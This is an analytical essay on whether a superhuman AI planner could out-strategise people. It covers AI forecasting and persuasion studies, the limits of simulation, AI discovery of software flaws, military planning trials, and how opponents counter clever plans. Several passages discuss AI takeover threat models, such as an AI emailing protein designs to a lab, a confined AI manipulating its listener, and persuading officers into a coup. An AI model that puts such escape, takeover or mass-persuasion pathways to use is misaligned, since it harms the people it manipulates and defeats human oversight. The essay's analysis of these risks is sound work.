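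On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. One man in Texas had built the winning bot in under 150 hours. AIs also took second and fifth place, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. While the contest was still running, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

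The forecaster who writes Telling the Future works with an AI forecasting company and thinks AI's main advantage is thoroughness. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, the company's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. People often rely on judgement because they don't have time for this much research, so some of the apparent limit on forecasting may only reflect how much research people have time to do.

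Winning money is a different test, because the forecaster has to find questions where the market is wrong. One of the developers of a rival bot, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That is nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks, while Yudkowsky's imagined trader would need 30 in a month. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and luck matters most at the very top of a large field. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, gained 6 percent on $100,000 over the summer.

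Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about forecasting has held so far. AI is about as accurate as the best people, and any lead is small. Their explanation is harder to confirm, because bots have improved so fast that they might match people and then surpass them. AI forecasts are also much cheaper and faster. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A planner could use such forecasts to compare thousands of possible moves where a human staff compares five.

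To compare moves, a planner needs a different kind of forecast from the ones in these contests. She has to predict what will happen if she sends the tanks through the Ardennes and what will happen if she doesn't. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander calls these conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year before he wrote and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told him that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person.

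Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win the next election. The forecast could be correct just because a bad economy would help them win, even if their victory wouldn't harm it. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see the effect.

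Forecasts over several years are also almost untested, because nobody has had time to check them. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. A forecaster at Mantic, a British company that builds forecasting AI, told The Economist that he thinks people still forecast better over longer periods. It is therefore unclear whether AI offers a planner a large gain on conditional or long-range questions, and a campaign plan depends on both.

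### How AI compares with the best persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated how much they agreed with a position on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured the effect of persuasion as the difference from this group.

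The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
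|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI changed opinions about 40 percent more than even the coached debaters did. The highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people.

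The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, see its instructions, and read what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more factual claims, but their one-point improvement was small enough to be chance.

AI's advantage in persuasion comes mostly from the amount it writes. It averaged 294 words a message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, and its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 a conversation. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell which claims were false.

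Measuring strategic slack means comparing plans that use the same resources. If typing speed counts as a resource, this experiment showed no slack between the best-prepared debaters and the AI, because they were equally persuasive at equal speed and length. The result fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that machines win where speed matters. It doesn't support Yudkowsky's idea of unknown pathways in human psychology, since the AI persuaded people by giving them a lot of information quickly. But the researchers told the AI to use that method, which had done best in earlier work, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a stranger one.

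### Whether AI can persuade people to act against their interests

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants talked with a canvasser or an AI, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

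The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. People who talked to the AI were 6 percentage points more likely to donate, and those who donated gave more. Every conversation was by text, so the canvassers may have done worse than they would in person, where most of them learned to canvass.

A donation costs the giver money, but this still doesn't test the prediction about self-interest, because many people want to help children and £1 is very little to lose. Kapoor and Narayanan had dismissed tests in which people gave up a £20 bonus, so an experiment with £1 at stake won't change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the donation as low-stakes, and say that the results may differ for large gifts or for votes. It is unclear whether AI is better than people at getting someone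 to act against their own interest, because nobody has tested this with enough at stake. Such an experiment would also be hard to run ethically, because the participants it persuaded would be harmed.

The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on those who had discussed policy, typically ten months earlier, had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any measurable effect on a new donation. AI's large initial advantage over expert persuaders therefore becomes small within a year. A campaign could hold its conversations in the week before an election, or repeat them, although the researchers haven't yet tested whether repetition sustains the effect.

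These averages are most useful to a planner who has to influence many people slightly, as in an election. They are less useful for a coup or a military deception, which may depend on one officer. Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a common story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in disaster. They think the brain is probably chaotic enough to make some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make such precise control impossible, though they call the question unsolved.

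Persuasion can shift average opinion without such precision, but it is much less dependable when a plan needs everyone to agree. The AI converted 48 percent of initial opponents on ordinary policy questions. If five people each independently had that chance of being won over, all five would agree only about 2.5 percent of the time. Convincing five officers to betray their government would surely be harder. A planner could improve these odds by approaching more people than the plan needs, but each person who refuses might report the plot.

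## Whether a winning plan can be found without trying it out

A planner can compare thousands of forecasts and still not know which plan will win until someone tries one. How quickly a superhuman planner could find winning strategies in a real conflict depends on how realistically it can practise and how much it can work out without practice.

### Why AlphaZero could learn chess in hours

AlphaZero started by playing random moves, knowing only the rules of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook the Stockfish of the time after four hours of training. The full training run took nine hours, during which it played 44 million games against itself.

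AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, along with an estimate v of the expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each training move, the program explored 800 continuations, guided by the network, and favoured the moves that turned out well. When the game ended, the rules supplied the true result, z. For each position, the program then adjusted the network to reduce

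error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here p is the network's probability for a move, and π is the share of the exploration that went to that move. The first term shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the second as it gives higher probability to the moves that were explored most. (A third term, omitted here, keeps the network's weights small.) The improved network then guides the next round of exploration.

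This method works quickly because chess is easy to rehearse. AlphaZero knew the rules perfectly, so a practice game was exactly like a real one. It could go back to any position and try another move, and nobody had to judge who had won. It also played about 1,360 games a second. A person who took an hour over each game would need 5,000 years to play all the games AlphaZero played.

The nine hours depended on 5,000 specialised chips playing practice games at once, which would have taken a single chip about five years. Extra chips speed up learning in chess because one practice game doesn't affect another. A general can't learn faster this way, because he can't fight many copies of the same war at once.

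All this practice gave AlphaZero good judgement. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it didn't lose once, even though it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Experience can therefore replace a great deal of calculation, but a planner in a real conflict needs a way to get that experience.

### No practice invasions

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that self-play can produce superhuman skill at most real problems. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he accepts that an imperfect simulator can work if the skills learned in it carry over to the real world. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and it could then solve a real one, with some caveats. But Lee argues that simulation gets much harder as the task gets more complex.

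His main example is Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. In 2021 the company said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but they still struggled with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers. To simulate an officer accurately, the company would have to simulate his brain. Lee also noted that Waymo didn't yet carry passengers on freeways. It began doing so in November 2025, but only after long testing on real freeways, which fits his view that simulation can't replace data from the road.

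Lee then imagines that Xi Jinping wants an AI to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. Nobody could simulate the decisions of millions of soldiers and civilians. The simulator would also need facts that reasoning alone can't supply, such as where Taiwan's troops are, whether it has secret weapons, how good morale is, and whether American voters would support intervention. And China couldn't correct its simulator against practice invasions the way Waymo corrects its own against millions of miles of real driving.

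Even a simulator that doesn't have to model people can leave out the most important thing. Lee's example is a rocket whose fuel sloshes and throws it off course. Engineers who know about that danger can simulate it, but they could also design the rocket to avoid it. Failures nobody has thought of will probably be missing from the simulator.

How much a poor simulator harms a planner's results depends on how she uses it. Suppose the true values of her plans vary randomly around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Her simulator estimates each plan's value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2, and she chooses the plan with the highest estimate.

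| Plans compared | True value of the chosen plan with an exact simulator | True value with the poor simulator | Value the poor simulator predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 10.9 |

With the poor simulator, comparing a thousand plans yields about as good a plan as comparing ten with an exact one. A large search still helps, even when the errors are twice as big as the differences between plans. But the chosen plan turns out only a fifth as good as the simulator predicted, which could be disastrous for a planner who trusts the prediction. The calculation assumes that the errors are random. If the simulator always gets one thing wrong, such as how fast tanks cross mud, a longer search will mostly find plans that look good only because of that mistake.

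Lee's argument is a strong objection to the idea that a machine could learn war as AlphaZero learned chess. It is a weaker objection to strategic slack, because human generals can't hold practice invasions either. A machine only has to plan better than they do from the same incomplete information, so a lot depends on how much more it could learn from each fact.

### Learning more from less

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* explores this question through scientists who work out most of an alien physics by the third picture they receive, without doing an experiment. The pictures arrive as flickering stars, one bit a second. The first is half a megabyte, and the world's scientists have ten years to study it before the next arrives. They test their theories by showing gifted students only the first 32 rows and checking whether the students' ideas predict the other 224.

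Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of what the evidence allowed. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen "the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that a bit unrelated to a question doesn't help answer it. But he thinks people are so far below this limit that it hardly matters.

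In Yudkowsky's story, humans have a far larger speed advantage than anyone claims for AI. Their escape takes three days for the aliens but half a billion years for humanity, which makes people about 60 billion times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be at least 10,000 times faster than people. Even the people in the story need someone to have done the experiments, though they learn more from the experiments in the aliens' physics papers than the aliens did.

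titotal, who is a computational physicist, answered the claim about the apple in detail. Three frames could show that objects exist in three dimensions and that they speed up as they fall. But a video of two apples would seem to contradict Newton's theory that masses attract each other, because the apples fall side by side and don't move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in ten seconds each would move only about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because of a slip in the arithmetic, which doesn't affect the point.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder.

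In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between objects with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. The evidence for general relativity came from small irregularities in Mercury's orbit and from photographs of a solar eclipse. Without such observations, titotal argues, a good reasoner should prefer simpler explanations, such as that a camera filming a falling object is on an accelerating spaceship. titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and another of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without using any law of gravity.

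Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would consider relativity, so titotal's argument doesn't strictly refute him. But it does show that a hypothesis is of little use to a planner that can't tell whether it is true. More frames don't help much, because the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

titotal concedes that a real AI would have far more to go on than two pictures. It could read everything people have published, including the results of their experiments. This reduces the problem a good deal in physics and chemistry. It helps less in a war, where the missing facts are often secrets or decisions that nobody has made yet. If an ally's public statements would be the same whether or not it intended to fight, a superintelligence could study them for a century and learn nothing about its intentions.

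### Plans that work the first time

In Yudkowsky's best-known scenario for an AI takeover, the AI emails protein designs to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the proteins, which starts a chain of ever more capable microscopic machines. In June 2022 a LessWrong user argued in *Contra EY* that this assumes the AI can invent several new technologies without trial and error. Sixty-three years passed between the first practical submarine and one that sank a warship, and 36 years between the first synthetic mRNA and a mass-produced mRNA vaccine. The user concluded that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers.

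These dates are a weak guide to how quickly a machine could work. One commenter objected that the count should start when people began to work seriously on a problem, since hardly anyone was trying to build better submarines for much of those 63 years. *Contra EY* also counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but the bomb came less than seven years after physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Another commenter agreed that an AI would need plenty of trial and error, but expected it to work much faster than humans if humans cooperated with it.

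*Contra EY* also raises the objection that perfect solutions can need too much computing, citing another forum user's point that many problems become exponentially harder as they grow. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to choose from. With 60 cities there are nearly as many routes as atoms in the observable universe, and nobody knows a method that finds the shortest route quickly in every case.

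A planner doesn't need the best solution, though, and good ones are much easier to find. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and they have found routes through almost two million cities that are within a fraction of a percent of the shortest possible. The theory concerns the hardest cases, which a planner may not face and can often avoid. A commenter on *Contra EY* suggests that an AI would build its machines only from proteins whose shapes it could predict, even if that made the design more complicated. Shin similarly kept the position simple against KataGo.

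The physicists of the Manhattan Project never tested a complete uranium bomb before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Its design was simple, and they trusted their calculations and laboratory measurements. The plutonium bomb needed explosives to squeeze a metal ball evenly from all sides, and they didn't trust their calculations for that, so they first exploded one in New Mexico. A planner may therefore get a new weapon right the first time if it chooses a design that is easy to predict and someone has already measured the important quantities. It would then have to give up plans that need a test, even if they might work better.

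### Software, where the test copy is the real thing

Software is the real-world domain most like chess. An attacker can usually run the target program on their own computer, restart it after every failed attempt, and see immediately whether an attack worked. They can also run thousands of copies side by side, and the target's owner notices none of this.

AI systems found many software flaws in 2026, some of them in code that experts had examined for decades. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic found it in a search of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated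 tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

The total is less certain than the individual cases. Human experts had checked 198 of the reports when Anthropic made its announcement. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them and were within one level of it in 98 percent. But developers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of all the flaws, so Anthropic couldn't safely publish the rest for outsiders to check.

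Developers who checked AI-reported flaws in their own software got mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, confirmed 22 flaws that an earlier Anthropic model found in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity, and later fixed 271 that Mythos Preview found. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five flaws that the model's report listed as confirmed, but accepted only one, of low severity. curl's code had already been checked many times, including with other AI tools, so it may have had fewer flaws left to find.

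This is the best evidence outside games that a machine can quickly find strategies that people have missed. The flaws were real and old, and many people had strong reasons to find them first. However, Mozilla's developers said they hadn't seen any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The slack existed mainly because there are few such researchers and a great deal of code. AI similarly gained on human forecasters through thorough research. In Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, by contrast, people lacked the knowledge to recognise the solution.

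A flaw in one program is also only one step in an attack on an organisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whole attacks on practice computer networks. One simulates a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring it to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10.

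The range had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Any practice copy also differs from a real company's network, because the attacker doesn't know exactly which machines the network contains or how the staff will react. AI agents did get into the systems of several outside organisations in 2026, so such attacks can work against at least some real targets.

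### A dogfight in a simulator

Military planners also practise in simulators, though theirs match reality much less closely. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight contest, for which eight teams had trained programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a gunfight against one opponent. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. Heron said its program had learned from about four billion simulations.

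The program often won by flying straight at the pilot and firing accurately just before the two planes passed. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the planes could collide. The program also always had its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors can't guarantee.

The program may have found a quirk of the simulator, where a crash only loses the round. It may also have found an option that pilots avoid because they want to live, but that an aircraft without a pilot could really use. Both explanations may be partly true, and the simulator can't show how much each contributed because it doesn't include the consequences of a real collision.

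DARPA went on to test AI in a real F-16 modified for experiments. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the final month, the aircraft fought practice dogfights against a human pilot under normal training rules. DARPA did not say who won. It took about three years to get from a 5–0 victory in simulation to a real aircraft, even though the physics of flight is far better understood than the behaviour of an enemy army.

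### AI against staff officers

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, in which software teams built AI tools for battle planning and officers tried them. *Air Force advances AI tools* (Dayton Daily News) reports that decisions in the first experiment took a seventh of the usual time. In the second, the tools made 30 times more recommendations than people working alone. According to the Department of War, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly as accurately as people.

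The third experiment, in September 2025, compared complete plans ("courses of action" in military terms) made by people and by AI tools. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's Air Force account, describes seven software teams working with American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a Navy ship that had lost power. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and the judges considered 48 percent of these viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

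The Air Force judged the plans itself, and it was also developing the system these tools were for. Its figures compare the best tool with the human planners as a whole. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the colonel in charge, John Ohlund, listed further caveats. The organisers had chosen unfamiliar problems and put the human planners under time pressure. Most of these planners knew only air operations, and one had two years' training. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of background, but only the people forgot some of it. The developers of the best tool had also reorganised all this material beforehand so that their program could read it.

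Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for use, and writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays manually. The Air Force ran a larger experiment in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early results again showed much faster decisions, though analysis was continuing.

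Even if the figures are right, they mostly measure mistakes. A plan passed if experienced officers saw nothing wrong with it, and nobody tried the plans in battle. More than half of the human plans had some fault, so hurried staff work has considerable slack, and software that stores every missile's range can remove much of it. But the test could not have identified a brilliant plan of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. The judges might even have rejected Manstein's 1940 plan, as his superiors did at first.

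Producing 300 solutions to a problem is useful only if someone can tell which is best. AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to do this, but the Air Force has to rely on another simulator or on officers, who can read only a few plans in the time available. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force psychologist who worked on the experiments, expects teams of people and machines to beat either working alone, which was true in chess only for a while.

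Simulators of whole wars have the gaps that Lee predicted. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a November 2026 talk by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis. He said the service doesn't really know how to include the fog of war in its wargames, even for its own side. He hopes AI could help by playing individual commanders and operators, and he plans to use it for both the American and enemy sides.

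An AI that plays a Chinese general will be only as realistic as the information behind it, and China hasn't recently fought a major war that the United States could observe. Chinese commanders may also think differently from Americans, as Niewood pointed out. The Air Force is asking the intelligence services how adversaries might use AI, so its simulated enemy also has to include an AI planner that nobody has seen in action.

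## How quickly opponents close the gaps that a clever plan exploits

A plan that wins once also shows the enemy how it works. In *Strategy*, a talk about his book of that name, Edward Luttwak (2002) argues that this makes war unlike business. A company with a good product can do better by selling more of it, but an army that keeps winning in the same way reaches a "culminating point of success", after which further victories weaken it because neutral countries begin to fear it and its defeated enemies find new allies. His examples include Napoleon, Hitler and Attila, whose Huns had better bows and moved faster than anyone they fought but failed when they pushed on into France.

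Luttwak applies the same logic to weapons. If somebody invented an antitank weapon that nothing could stop, he says, there would be no more tanks, so the weapon would have nothing left to destroy. The inventor would still benefit because the enemy would have to fight without tanks, but the benefit would be smaller than the first battle suggested. Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace*, a review of the book, reports his view that new technology gives only a brief advantage before the other side counters it.

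Luttwak defines surprise as the moment when the enemy is not reacting. A plan therefore does most of its damage before the response begins. But the usual ways of achieving surprise all reduce an army's fighting power. Reason's review, *The Paradoxes of War*, lists several, such as attacking at night, moving without proper preparation or taking the difficult route. The German columns stuck in the Ardennes in 1940 were weakened in this way.

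How much of a clever plan's gain opponents can remove depends on where the gain came from. An opponent can stop making a particular mistake but may never learn to match better play, as grandmasters have found against chess engines.

Armies may also be slow to respond. In *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, a study for the US Army War College, Echevarria (2010) disputes Luttwak's paradoxes and the similar popular claim that American strength in conventional war drives enemies towards guerrilla methods. He objects that this assumes change is easier for America's enemies than for America. Most groups that use such methods were using them long before the 1991 Gulf War showed American strength. China's army has modernised since the 1980s while keeping its basic doctrine, People's War. Israel's army did change course, moving to counterterrorism training and then back after Hezbollah fought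 it more conventionally in 2006.

Echevarria's cases concern whole ways of fighting, which depend on politics and tradition. Luttwak said that even the best strategy would shift only about 4 percent of the American defence budget. Soldiers can change a radio frequency much faster than an army can change its way of fighting, so how long a plan keeps working depends on what the enemy must change to stop it.

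### Why some gaps stay open

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why competition can't remove every mistake from a market. If share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do any. But then prices couldn't reflect that information, so some mispricing has to remain to make research worthwhile.

In their model, a trader can pay a cost c to learn something about a share's future value, or can simply read the price. The market settles where both choices are equally good. If a measures how much traders dislike risk, this happens when

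uncertainty left after reading the price / uncertainty left after doing the research = e^(2ac)

If 2ac equals 1, where a is traders' risk aversion and c is the cost of research, the variance of the share's value is 2.7 times as high for a trader who relies on the price as for one who did the research. If research becomes ten times cheaper, the ratio falls to 1.1. The slack in the market therefore depends on what its present competitors must spend to search.

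A newcomer who searches much more cheaply should find opportunities that nobody else thought worth the effort. Suppose 1,000 mistakes have values spread evenly between $0 and $200, and each costs $100 to find. Competitors who can tell roughly where the valuable ones are will take those worth more than $100 and leave about 500, worth $25,000 in total. A machine that finds a mistake for $1 can collect almost all of that. The old software flaws that AI found in 2026 probably fit this pattern.

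Every remaining mistake in this example is worth less than $100, so cheaper search produces many small gains, unless some large prize was extremely expensive to find, which Yudkowsky thinks is common. The newcomer keeps its advantage only while its rivals lack the same tool. If everyone can search for $1, only mistakes worth less than $1 will remain.

War may leave more slack than markets do. A trader who spots a mistake earns money within days, and thousands of others are looking for the same one. An army at peace has few ways to learn that its plan is bad, and an officer who finds a flaw may get no reward for saying so. The French high command did nothing with Prételat's warning about the Ardennes, even though it had taken very little effort to produce.

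### How long a plan has to work

Suppose a plan removes 10 percent of a rival's remaining strength each week until the rival counters it. After T weeks the rival has 0.9^T of its original strength left. The table also shows stronger plans.

| Strength removed each week | Left if countered after 3 weeks | After 10 weeks | After 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 73 percent | 35 percent | 4 percent |
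| 30 percent | 34 percent | 3 percent | Almost nothing |
| 65 percent | 4 percent | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

A plan that would be decisive against a rival that needs thirty weeks to respond is only a nuisance to one that needs three. To do as much damage in three weeks as the weakest plan does in thirty, a plan would have to remove 65 percent a week. A plan therefore has to win almost immediately or keep working after the rival responds.

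Rebuilding makes this harder. If the rival also replaces 5 percent of its original strength every week, the 10 percent plan can never bring it below half its original strength, even if the rival finds no counter, because at that level weekly losses equal replacements.

A planner can keep weakening a rival that counters every plan, as long as it keeps finding new ones. Suppose each plan works for three weeks, the rival loses 10 percent of what it has left in each of those weeks, and the planner starts looking for the next plan as soon as it launches the last. If the search takes six weeks, a plan is working half the time, and after thirty weeks the rival has 21 percent left. If the search takes three weeks, the rival has 4 percent left. But if the rival uses AI of its own to counter each plan in one week, it keeps 35 percent even when the search takes three weeks. In this example the result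 depends on the ratio between the time to find a plan and the time to counter it, so tools that speed up both sides equally don't change it.

### Fourth downs in American football

Some mistakes last for years after everyone has had a chance to learn about them. In American football, for example, a team has four attempts to advance ten yards. On the fourth it can try again, but if it falls short, the other team gets the ball at that spot. Most teams kick instead, either for three points or to push the opponent back.

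The economist David Romer studied this choice in a 2006 paper, *Do Firms Maximize?* From about 700 professional games played from 1998 to 2000, he estimated how many points each field position was worth, then compared kicking with trying again. He looked only at first quarters, when maximising points is nearly the same as maximising the chance of winning. Teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where his analysis favoured trying again. He estimated that better choices would raise a team's chance of winning a game by about two percentage points, or one extra win every three seasons.

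Romer had circulated a working version in 2002. In the early 2000s, teams made about 15 fourth-down attempts each per season. The number did not clearly rise until around 2018, after the Philadelphia Eagles had won the championship with an unusually aggressive approach, and it reached about 25 in 2021. Many of the early attempts came from losing teams that had no other choice in the last minutes, so the change was probably larger in situations where teams did have a choice. The league took more than fifteen years to adopt a free improvement that anyone could read about.

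Fear of blame explains this better than the effort of finding the strategy, since anyone could read the analysis for free after 2002. In November 2009 Bill Belichick, coach of the New England Patriots, tried for two yards on fourth down while leading Indianapolis by six points with about two minutes left. His team fell short and lost by one point, and commentators attacked the decision for days, although several analysts defended it. A coach who kicks and loses gets much less criticism. Generals and politicians face similar pressure, so they may also be afraid to use plans that anyone could know about.

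The football case is still modest evidence that slack is large. All the teams made nearly the same mistake, and the first to correct it would have gained one extra win in about fifty games.

### A fund that kept its secret

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is a well-known example of an advantage that rivals couldn't remove. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that it earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees and 39 percent after fees from 1988 to 2018. The firm hires mathematicians and physicists to find small patterns in prices, and it keeps its methods secret.

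Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, one of the firm's leaders, saying that Medallion is right on 50.75 percent of its trades. If each trade were an even bet of $1, the average profit would be 1.5 cents. Ten thousand independent trades would earn $150 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, so a loss would still be fairly common. A million trades would earn $15,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, so a loss would be almost impossible. Go programs have the same kind of advantage over professionals, and it depends on making a very large number of decisions.

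Medallion also can't grow, because its trades move prices against it. Renaissance therefore pays out the profits and has kept the fund at around $10 billion. At that size, a 66 percent return is $6.6 billion a year, less than a hundredth of one percent of a stock market worth $100 trillion. Renaissance's funds for outside investors are larger, trade more slowly, and have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76 percent, while the largest outside fund lost about a fifth. After thirty years of superior prediction, Medallion's owners are very rich but don't come close to controlling the market.

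Patterns don't last as well once they are known. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 methods that academics had published for predicting share returns. The returns from using them were 26 percent lower after the period the original researchers had studied and 58 percent lower after publication, which still left about two-fifths of the gain. Some of the fall must come from patterns that were partly luck, but the extra drop after publication suggests that traders read the papers and acted on them.

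### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides lose equipment every day, so they have strong reasons to respond at once. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a US House committee in March 2024 that about 70 percent of Excalibur satellite-guided artillery shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, only 6 percent did. Ukrainian assessments reported by the Washington Post describe a slower fall, over several months, to under 10 percent. Patt estimated that a new weapon stays at peak effectiveness for about two weeks.

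Russia closed another gap in 2025. The Financial Times reported in October that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. Russia had apparently changed the missiles so that they dived or swerved just before impact. Monthly figures are noisy and also depend on how many interceptors Ukraine had left, but a fall that large is unlikely to be chance.

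Once a counter works, the other side looks for a way around it, as the use of drones in Ukraine shows. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and by 2024 it was stopping a large share of attacks. Russia then began to use drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them as they fly. They don't use radio, so jammers can't affect them. Ukraine built its own, and both sides hung nets over roads to catch them. The fibre limits a drone's range and carrying capacity, so ordinary radio drones remained useful wherever jamming was weak.

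Neither army has won the war with any of these devices. Each plan has worked for between a few weeks and a year, and never did enough damage in that time to stop the enemy from countering it. In June 2025 Ukraine tried to gain a great deal at once by raiding Russia's bombers, but Russia moved them before Ukraine could repeat the raid.

Both sides had similar engineers and similar access to Chinese parts, so these cycles are weak evidence about a contest in which one side thinks far better. That side might invent new devices in days, but it would still have to manufacture thousands of them and train soldiers to use them, while the enemy might only have to update its jammers' software to counter them.

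### Software flaws before and after disclosure

A software flaw that only an attacker knows about can go unfixed for years. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 secret exploits (working methods of attack) in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The exploits stayed usable for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, although a quarter lasted less than 18 months. Outsiders independently found only about 6 percent of the flaws in a typical stockpile each year.

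These figures predate AI systems that could search code well. If defenders search with the same tools as attackers, they should find many more of the flaws that attackers are saving, so secret exploits should last less time. Someone still has to write a fix for each flaw and get people to install it.

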